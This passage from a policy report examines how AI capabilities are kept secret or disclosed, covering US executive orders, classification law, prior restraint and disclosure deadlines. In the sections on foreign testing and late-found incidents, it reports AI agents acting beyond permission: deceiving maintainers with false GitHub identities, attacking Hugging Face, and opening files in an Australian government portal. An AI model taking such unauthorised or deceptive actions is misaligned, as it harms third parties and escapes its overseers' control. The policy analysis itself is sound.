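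The nuclear comparison is weakest on what a born-secret category should cover. A physicist can usually tell whether a calculation concerns a bomb, but a method that makes AI training more efficient helps a model translate letters as much as it helps one break into computers. A born-secret category for AI would therefore either include a great deal of ordinary research or leave out the methods that matter. A category limited to particular results, such as a working attack on a widely used cipher, would be easier to define.

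Scientists also began keeping dangerous research secret without a statute requiring it. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany. One paper showed that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. The physicists decided for themselves what to keep secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI partly did when they withheld their cryptographic methods in 2026.

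### What companies may leave out of securities filings

Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Paragraph 3 lifts both duties from anyone who cooperates with a national-security agency under a specific written directive that the agency's head issues with presidential authority. Each directive must state the facts it covers, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. The agency head must send the intelligence committees of Congress a summary of the directives every October.

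The paragraph covers only books and controls, although people sometimes describe it as permission to hide secret work from investors. A separate SEC rule, Rule 0-6, lets a company leave classified information out of a filing. In its place, the company files a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or that its status is still undecided.

That substitute statement is worth copying. Readers learn from it that something is missing and which agency wanted it left out, without learning the secret. An AI developer with a classified capability could file the same kind of statement in place of its capability report, and a regulator would then have an official to question about the omission.

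| Legal means | Who decides | How long it lasts | Compensation or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | A defence agency, through the Patent Office | One year, renewable without limit | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce; claim for damages |
| Restricted Data | Congress sets the category; the Department of Energy releases information from it | Until release | Continuing review by the department; possible award for an inventor |
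| Section 13(b)(3) directive | Head of a national-security agency, under presidential authority | One year, renewable | No compensation; yearly summary to the intelligence committees |

None of these fits a privately funded AI model well. The first depends on a patent application, the second on nuclear content and the third on accounting duties that mainly bind public companies. To stop a developer from announcing an ordinary cyber or biological capability, officials would probably have to persuade it or go to court.

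### The constitutional limit on forbidding publication

A government order forbidding a developer to disclose its system would face a First Amendment challenge in court as a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked, and the government asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, holding that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Some of the justices also noted that Congress had passed no law authorising the order.

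In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren forbade *The Progressive* to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and unclassified sources. Warren relied on the Atomic Energy Act and on the danger that the article would help another country build the bomb. He wrote that wrongly stopping the article would limit the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and no appeals court decided whether Warren had been right.

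Mark and Scher apply this standard to AI. They think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though courts may protect commercial research less. They say a classification scheme that stopped researchers from publishing would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, so it might have to persuade a judge that misaligned AI poses one.

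They are more optimistic about requiring approval before a developer releases a model. They think model weights probably don't count as protected speech, although algorithms probably do, and that a licensing process can include procedural safeguards for the developer. They concede that the law on software is unsettled. A mathematician named Bernstein challenged the government's licence requirement for exporting encryption software as a restraint on his speech and won in a district court, but the case produced no binding precedent. They also think either scheme would need a new statute, because they expect courts to deny executive agencies so large a power unless Congress clearly grants it.

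A ban on disclosing a capability would be harder to defend than either. The sentence "our model can break this cipher" is ordinary speech, with no code or method in it. To forbid it, the government would have to show that disclosing the fact alone would do immediate harm. It would have a better case for blocking publication of the attack itself, which more closely resembles Morland's article. Even then, the government's own statements could weaken its case. A company resisting an injunction over the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 could have quoted the agencies' assurance that the discoveries posed no immediate threat.

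These limits protect a developer that wants to speak, but they don't help the public when the developer agrees to stay silent. A company that depends on government contracts and export licences has reasons to agree. The agreement can also bind the company if it later wants to speak. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book because he had signed a promise to submit his writing for review and published the book without doing so.

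### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on cooperation throughout. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

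In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that would get it early to protect critical infrastructure. Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models.

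The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The public may wait much longer, though press accounts often shorten the rule to 30 days before release. For example, if the government gets access on 1 September and the partners on 1 October, and the partners then spend two months repairing their systems before the public release, the public gets the model on 1 December, three months after the government. The order doesn't require anyone to tell the public about the model in the meantime.

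The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or do most of its developer's research, would be covered only if it was also good enough at hacking. A developer's staff can start using a model without triggering any duty under the order. The order also gives developers no right to challenge a designation in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a target. The order also set up a clearinghouse in which the Treasury and other agencies work with companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This resembles the coordinator in the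 2024 proposal on dual-use capabilities, but it handles software flaws rather than reports of what models can do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

### A framework the public can't read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House then refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* likewise relied only on an official's statement that it was complete. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the arrangement.

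Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected the reported terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national-security risk. Someone familiar with the briefing told her that neither phrase had a clear definition.
- It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
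- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, not an early version.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model sits in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

The third item narrows what the order permits. A developer may ask about a model still under development, but if officials want to see only versions that are nearly ready to launch, the company's staff could use earlier ones for months before the review. In contrast, Nolan takes the last item to mean that a company's staff might lose some access to their own model while the government examines it. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal use more directly than any of the state laws do, though only for up to 30 days and only when the developer volunteers.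 The item could also mean only that few people may enter the secure environment, and outsiders can't tell which reading is correct without the text.

Critics with different views on how strictly to regulate AI agreed that the secrecy was a mistake. ARI, which wants stronger federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that protects the public and objected that only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency, not the national-security agencies, to oversee frontier AI in the open. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a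 coalition of groups from left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

Stan's title states the commercial complaint. Officials showed the framework mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. A company that has read it can plan a launch around the review, while a smaller competitor can't tell whether its model qualifies. Some open-model companies told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Others thought avoiding the review would help companies that are behind catch up. The exclusion also means the framework doesn't cover the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies that worry Washington most.

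The administration's reasons for keeping the framework secret are harder to find than the criticism. The order calls for a classified benchmark but doesn't classify the framework. The argument for classifying the benchmark is obvious, since a published test would show foreign governments which abilities American officials fear and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. The order's preamble mentions protecting American technology from theft and sparing companies burdensome regulation, but neither purpose explains why the public can't read the terms of a voluntary agreement. The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, whose deadlines it announced in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

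The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

### How voluntary the arrangement is

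Conner, like Thierer, calls the system de facto licensing, despite section 3(c). A developer has some reason to fear consequences if it refuses. By 9 July, before the framework existed, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to a Congressional Research Service list of matters for Congress to consider. The administration reportedly used temporary export controls to do this.

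Export controls would suit that purpose. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence before foreigners may have it, and it doesn't have to publish the letter. One such letter restricted Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China, and the public learned of it in 2022 because Nvidia disclosed it to investors. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export, which would affect almost any AI laboratory. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary rulemaking procedures and from much of the usual court review, and a company gets no compensation for lost sales.

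An export control restricts who may use a model and does not prohibit the company from describing it, but a company negotiating to have the control lifted will be careful about what it says. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order. A developer that has watched a competitor lose permission to serve its customers may well volunteer for a 30-day review, and may not want to criticise it afterwards.

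### Which government tests first

Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute would lose the most. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real programs. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours but still doesn't fully understand why the models turned to real targets. The foreign institute's tests found something the developers needed to know, but also showed that such tests can themselves do harm.

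The administration has reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before the British institute does. This request is milder than a ban and fits the order's wording. If the institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", its turn comes after the American government's 30 days. The order neither includes nor excludes allied governments, and it describes the partners' purpose as promoting secure innovation and protecting infrastructure, so American officials could decide either way.

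The institute has less time if it goes second. Suppose a company has 40 days between finishing a model and launching it. If both governments start on the first day, each can have 40 days. If the Americans go first and use their full 30, the British get ten, and the company will have settled most of its launch plans by the time the British results arrive. The company could extend the 40 days, but it would lose sales with each extra day.

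The American agencies do have one good argument for going first. If a model can break encryption that American forces use, they will want to know before any other government does, even a friendly one. That would justify a short head start when early tests find such a capability, but not the same 30 days for every model. Parallel testing also gives some protection against a mistake or a political decision in one capital, because officials in Washington can't suppress a result that British officials already have.

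### Secret capabilities, thresholds and rules

The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026 are the clearest case of a private developer and the state keeping a capability secret together. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their strongest models. When the NSA issued its warning on 2 December, an official would not name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare wrote that he couldn't give all the details yet, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026) reports.

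A disclosure rule can allow that kind of secrecy. The public knew that the capability existed and which officials had helped decide what to withhold, and administrators knew which standards to move to. But the secrecy still carried a risk. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. An organisation that doesn't know which of its methods is weak may therefore keep sending messages that someone will eventually read. Officials should have to weigh that risk each time they extend the secrecy.

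When the threshold is secret, a developer may not know that it has anything to report. Under a voluntary framework, it can ask the NSA but doesn't have to. That would defeat the presumption of concealment, because a court can't fairly presume that a company knew its model had passed a mark the company had never seen. Congress could require developers to submit their strongest models for the classified test, and count the reporting deadline from the day the NSA director tells them the result. The exact tasks and pass mark could stay secret. The NSA could still describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to break into fully updated versions of common software without human help, and publish how many models passed it each year.

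A secret rule is much harder to justify. The rule determines who must submit a model, at what stage, to which officials, for how long and with what right of appeal. Publishing those details wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. While the rule stays secret, Congress as a whole can't judge whether it works, competitors can't tell whether officials apply it evenly, and a developer left out of the briefing can't comply even if it wants to. American law generally doesn't let an agency hold people to a rule it should have published but didn't, unless they had actual notice of its terms. That protection mostly doesn't apply to this framework because it is voluntary, and the large companies have had notice anyway.

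Congress has dealt with secret rules before. In 2006 the court that supervises intelligence surveillance, which sits in private, began approving the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under a statute that let agencies demand "relevant" business records. Readers of the statute could not have guessed this, and most of the public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never allowed the collection. That year Congress required the government to review the surveillance court's significant decisions for release and to publish as much of them as it safely could, or at least a summary. The AI framework could likewise keep the test tasks and scores in a classified annex and publish everything else in the Federal Register.

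## Programmes that governments run themselves

When a government builds or adapts an AI model itself, no company has to file a report about it. State laws such as SB 53 can't require the federal government to report either, because a state generally may not regulate federal operations without Congress's consent. Outsiders depend for information on what officials and contractors choose to announce, and on the government's own secrecy rules.

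### What is on the public record

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory said at the time that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on that network, for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The model runs on the laboratory's own chips, so the laboratory must hold a copy of the weights.

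The laboratory's weapons scientists do secret work with o3, a model OpenAI had released to the public in April. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory's announcement, so its paying customers had a better model than the scientists.

Companies also adapt models for classified customers. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025 and said they refuse less often when given classified material. On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, named eight companies that would supply AI for its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is not on the list because it had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. In *DOD poised to move all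 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an under secretary says the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September.

Unlike the other companies, Reflection had not yet released any model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Soldiers could in principle get its first model before the public hears of it.

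Outsiders know much less about how the classified versions differ from the public ones. OpenAI says it supplies its models to the department only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and does not provide versions with their "guardrails off". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records released after a lawsuit. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can refuse less and still have safeguards. To know what the military version can do, the public would need to see its test results, which the commercial version's system card doesn't contain.

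None of this shows that a government has secretly trained a frontier model. The nearest thing to a hint is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, in which President Trump allowed agencies to develop AI internally where a commercial product would not suit the mission or its security. He also told agencies to change how they buy AI because their staff have weaker models than the public. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with Claude, what took four hours on government systems. This is decent evidence that most of the government is behind, but it isn't evidence either way about a small project that most officials don't know exists.

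Most writers who discuss a secret state project describe it as hypothetical. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safety rules for a project under direct US government control but takes no position on whether one is likely. It notes that a congressional commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024. That recommendation was public, and it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

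### Who may classify, and what

The United States classifies information almost entirely under *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009), which President Obama signed. The order is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives issued guidance under it as recently as 17 August (ISOO, 2026).

Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority may decide that new information is classified. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure would do to national security, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. Two of them fit AI closely, namely scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. A contractor's engineer can't classify anything on her own authority. If a test result seems to need classification,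 she must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

Most classification is derivative, meaning that staff copy the markings from an older document or follow a guide that lists which facts are secret. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the last usable figures. In 2017, officials made 58,501 original decisions and staff made 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 for each original decision. An agency that put "model performance on cyber tasks" in its guide could therefore keep every later test log secret without anyone considering the models individually.

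Under Obama's order, officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if they doubt the level they must choose the lower one. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security must stay unclassified.

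These are good rules, but they would do little to stop officials from classifying news of an AI capability. Nobody can sue over the rule on doubt, because the order denies any right to judicial review of it. The rule on basic research depends on the words "clearly related", and an official who regards all frontier AI as a matter of national security will find most research on it related. If an agency's model escaped its controls during a test, the ban on hiding mistakes would forbid officials to classify the incident to avoid embarrassment. They could still classify it because it revealed a weakness in a government system, and an outsider couldn't tell which reason they had acted on. People with clearance can challenge the decision internally, and the order forbids reprisals against those who do.

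### When a classified record comes out

The official who classifies information must set a date or event for its release, normally within 10 years and at most 25, except for a few subjects such as human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Regardless of that date or event, records of permanent historical value are generally declassified on 31 December of the 25th year after the year they were created. Such a record written on 1 March 2026 would be declassified on 31 December 2051.

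Agencies can claim nine exemptions, several of which could apply to AI. The relevant ones cover information whose release would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, impair American codebreaking, impair the use of the latest technology in a weapon system, or reveal current vulnerabilities. Most exempt records become public after 50 years, in this case at the end of 2076, but agencies can ask to keep some secret for 75 years or longer.

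Records without permanent historical value can stay classified until the agency destroys them on its normal schedule. If archivists put a replaced model's weights and test logs in that category, the public might never learn what the model could do.

Anyone can ask for a review sooner, but the request has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard for a programme nobody has heard of. The agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. If it ignores a request for a year, the requester can appeal to a panel of officials from six departments and offices. Under ISOO's guidance, the panel can send the case back to the agency for up to another year, so a requester can wait more than two years without a first decision. The panel's rulings bind the agency unless the agency's head persuades the President to overrule them.

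A president can bypass these procedures, either to release information or to keep it secret. In July 2026 Trump said that his acting intelligence director could declassify "whatever" he wanted, and a former official worried about exposing cyber exploits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Congress has its own procedures, and some give it the final decision (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Senate, for example, can vote to publish intelligence over a president's objection, though senators have been very reluctant to do so.

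### Who hears about a secret programme in the meantime

The most sensitive work goes into special access programmes, which are open to fewer people than ordinary classified work. Only a few cabinet-level officials can create one, and they must review each programme every year. An agency can exclude inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) and admit only the office's director.

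The Defense Department must report on these programmes to the defence committees of Congress every year, with costs and milestones, and must notify them at least 30 days before starting a new one. If the Secretary decides that reporting to the full committees would harm national security, he can waive the report and tell only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. A similar statute covers the nuclear weapons laboratories. For intelligence work, the President must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including of significant activities that agencies are still planning. In extraordinary cases, he can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders.

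So a few legislators would probably know that a large secret AI programme existed, but they might not know what its model could do. The reports cover programmes and spending, so an agency could gain a striking new ability by fine-tuning a model inside an existing programme without triggering a new notice. Most of the AI on classified networks is not in a special access programme.

Legislators may also be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned in a restricted briefing about the warrantless surveillance that the Bush administration had begun after the September 2001 attacks. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme. A senator who heard a model's score on a cyber test in such a briefing would have much the same difficulty.

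Inspectors general are well placed to check classified programmes because they have staff with clearance and can demand documents. But they work inside the agencies they examine, and the Defense Secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security as long as he informs Congress. They are also easier to remove than Congress intended. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

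### The rules written for AI

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 came with a framework that banned certain uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, for example, or to remove humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. They also had to send the National Security Advisor a list of their high-impact uses every year.

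NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. A committee on national security systems and the White House budget office had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a replacement policy with reporting requirements. Where appropriate, they were to keep it close to the rules for civilian agencies, which require lists of AI uses. A classified annex was due by the same date.

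Commentators disagree about whether the change made policy more or less cautious. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that agencies get little guidance on how to respect civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from caution to speed. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reads the memorandum together with Executive Order 14409 as a turn towards caution. The change makes less difference to disclosure than any of them might suggest. Biden's framework had agencies list their uses of AI, not what the models could do, and send the list to a White House official. Trump's memorandum also directs reports to more senior officials within the executive branch, and it requires none to Congress.

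Congress has added a few duties. The defence act for 2025 requires periodic reports until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the defence department has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 set up a committee in the department to study AI far more advanced than today's, including AGI, and to report to the defence committees by the end of January 2027. Neither act requires an agency to tell anyone when its model reaches a new capability.

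### Europe, Britain and China

The EU AI Act excludes systems that are put on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. The main reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies to police use of a military system lent by a ministry, and a company selling one system to both armies and hospitals has to comply. The exclusion also mentions only systems, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties for the model even if an army is among its customers. A model that a defence ministry trained for itself and never shared would fall entirely outside the Act, and no other EU law would require the ministry to report it.

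In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine members of the Commons and the Lords, oversees the intelligence agencies. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and the Prime Minister can remove passages from its reports before publication. The Ministry of Defence has a directive on dependable AI, but it mainly sets out who inside the ministry approves a system and is accountable for it.

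China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public and expressly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a military model or a company's internal one. China's state secrets law, as revised in 2024, normally allows secrecy for up to 30 years at the top level, 20 at the middle level and 10 at the lowest. On paper those limits resemble the American ones, but in China no legislature, court or press can push for release when officials extend them. Outsiders learn about Chinese military AI mostly from procurement notices and state media.

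### Secrets that an agency must justify

The United States has a procedure in which agencies must argue for keeping a dangerous technical secret. Intelligence agencies collect unknown software flaws to break into foreign computers, but the same flaws leave American hospitals and banks exposed. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds or obtains such a flaw submits it for review. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object. Disputes they can't settle go to a board representing ten departments and offices. The board includes the CIA, the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office, but also Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want the flaw repaired.

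The default is to tell the vendor about the flaw, ideally within seven business days of the decision. An agency that wants to keep the flaw secret has to show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. If the board agrees, it reviews the decision every year until the flaw is fixed or becomes public.

The worst known failure came before the charter. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for about five years when someone stole EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. The agency then warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attackers used it to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

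It's hard to tell how well the process works now. The government told Congress that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that the board had decided in earlier years to keep secret, so the yearly review evidently ends some secrecy. But the government doesn't publish how many flaws it kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed. Critics also point out that the NSA, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, runs the board's secretariat, and that a president could change the charter without asking Congress.

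A larger loophole is the exception for agreements with outsiders. If a company sells an agency a hacking tool on condition of confidentiality, the government may be unable to disclose the flaw the tool exploits. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California, then did not submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. For AI, the same exception would exempt most models from disclosure, since agencies buy nearly all of theirs from companies.

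A board for AI capabilities would have one advantage over the board for flaws, which is that disclosure would do agencies less harm. An agency loses the use of a flaw once the vendor repairs it. If it announces that it has a model far better at hacking than any on sale, it gives up some surprise, which can be valuable, but it can keep using the model. The yearly review would be too slow, however, because the secret model would often be out of date before the board looked at it again. A strong model could also overwhelm the existing process by finding more flaws in a week than the board now discloses in a year.

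### Three exceptions for classified work

Suppose a disclosure law applies to the government as well as to companies, and on 1 March 2027 an American intelligence agency starts using a model it has adapted in secret. In tests, the model takes control of 40 of 50 fully updated phones without human help, which no model on sale can do. The table shows what would happen under three possible exceptions to the law, with example deadlines.

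| | Full exemption | Report to a cleared body | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it in 2027 | The agency, and whichever officials and legislators it chooses or has to tell | An oversight body with clearance and its own testers | Everyone |
| What they learn | Perhaps only a programme name and a budget | The score, the number of attempts, the safeguards and who has access | That the government has a model beyond the public frontier in cyber operations |
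| When | No set date | Within days | By a fixed date, with the details withheld for six months at a time |
| When the public hears | Normally 31 December 2052 | The same, unless the body can publish a summary | In 2027 |

An exemption is reasonable for targets, sources and current operations, but much harder to justify for the existence of a capability. The strongest argument for a full exemption is that a secret is safest when the fewest people know it. Yet the NSA told hardly anyone about EternalBlue, and thieves got it anyway. The NSA's silence also left the people it could harm less prepared. The adapted phone-hacking model could leak in the same way. Agencies can also argue that they already have lawyers, testers and inspectors general, and that a new body would understand the work less well than they do. But Kokotajlo's objection to letting a few insiders judge a system's safety would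 apply to the phone-hacking model too.

A cleared body would create security risks, because each additional reader might leak secrets and its collection of reports from every agency would be worth stealing. Legislators could reduce both risks by keeping the body small, leaving model weights, exploits and targets out of the reports, and having staff read test logs on the agency's premises. Agencies already share comparable secrets with congressional committees.

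A more serious worry is that such a body would adopt the agencies' views. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review of commercial models staffed by intelligence officials and shaped by industry would not be independent. This concern is stronger when an agency owns the model. Hastings-Woodhouse's design partly addresses it. She would have Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model, and a dissent channel that must resolve concerns rather than just record them. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. The reporting threshold would be well below the level of unacceptable risk, so that the board would still have time to act.

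There is also a precedent for fast reporting. In 1959 the government set up a system called CRITIC to carry urgent warnings to the President, and within a year it had cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour. But most of her reports stay within the project and the executive branch. A disclosure rule should also require the board to brief the intelligence and defence committees with a technical adviser present, so that senators have the technical advice Rockefeller lacked.

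Agencies would fight a public notice harder than any other exception, because in their view the existence of a capability can itself be the secret. A foreign ministry that reads about an American model good at taking over phones may stop using phones, and a rival government may speed up its own programme or send more spies. If notices appeared only when an agency had a capability to report, adversaries could also infer from a year without notices that it had none.

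Congress could address the last problem by requiring a statement on the same date every six months, in the same few broad categories, whether or not anything had changed. The statement would still reveal a little, but governments have continued secret programmes after this kind of disclosure before. US officials kept even the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, classified for three decades. They acknowledged it in 1992, and the satellites continued to operate. In the late 1990s the CIA argued in court that publishing the total intelligence budget would damage national security. Since 2007 the law has required the government to publish that total every year, and the government does so without explaining what the money buys.

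These precedents are weaker than they look, because a target cannot learn from a budget figure which of its devices is unsafe. The notice should therefore name the broad field and leave out the agency, the method and the kind of device. In the rare case where naming even the field would point to one weakness, the cleared body could postpone the notice, as long as it had the full report.

Renewals need the most care. The cleared body would decide them, whereas with secrecy orders on inventions, the agency that wants the secret also certifies the need for it. The details would be disclosed unless the agency showed what harm disclosure would still do. The body would publish how many extensions it had granted and how old the oldest one was. An agency with a good reason could keep its methods secret for many years, but it would have to justify this to the body twice a year.

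## How a hidden capability would be found, and what follows

A developer or agency that breaks a disclosure rule is unlikely to report the breach, so somebody else has to find the system. An employee may come forward, an auditor may come across the model, or computing records may show undeclared work. Victims may notice what the system does, or foreign spies may discover it.

### Two incidents that OpenAI found late

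The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced this the next day. One of the models involved was an advanced internal prototype. Because Hugging Face had noticed the attack, the public learned that an unreleased model could break into another company's systems.

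In Australia, OpenAI knew about a breach before the victim did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | An OpenAI agent opened files in the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of past agent runs |
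| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard |

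The email came 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI knew about the incident for at least the last 29 of those days, which it said it had spent "validating and investigating the facts". A deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only those 29 days. To shorten the first 55, a law would have to make developers check their agents' logs promptly. The breach was probably not serious enough to count as a critical safety incident under New York's or California's law, and neither law makes a developer tell a foreign government. If it had counted, New York's 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August and California's 15-day rule by 27 August.

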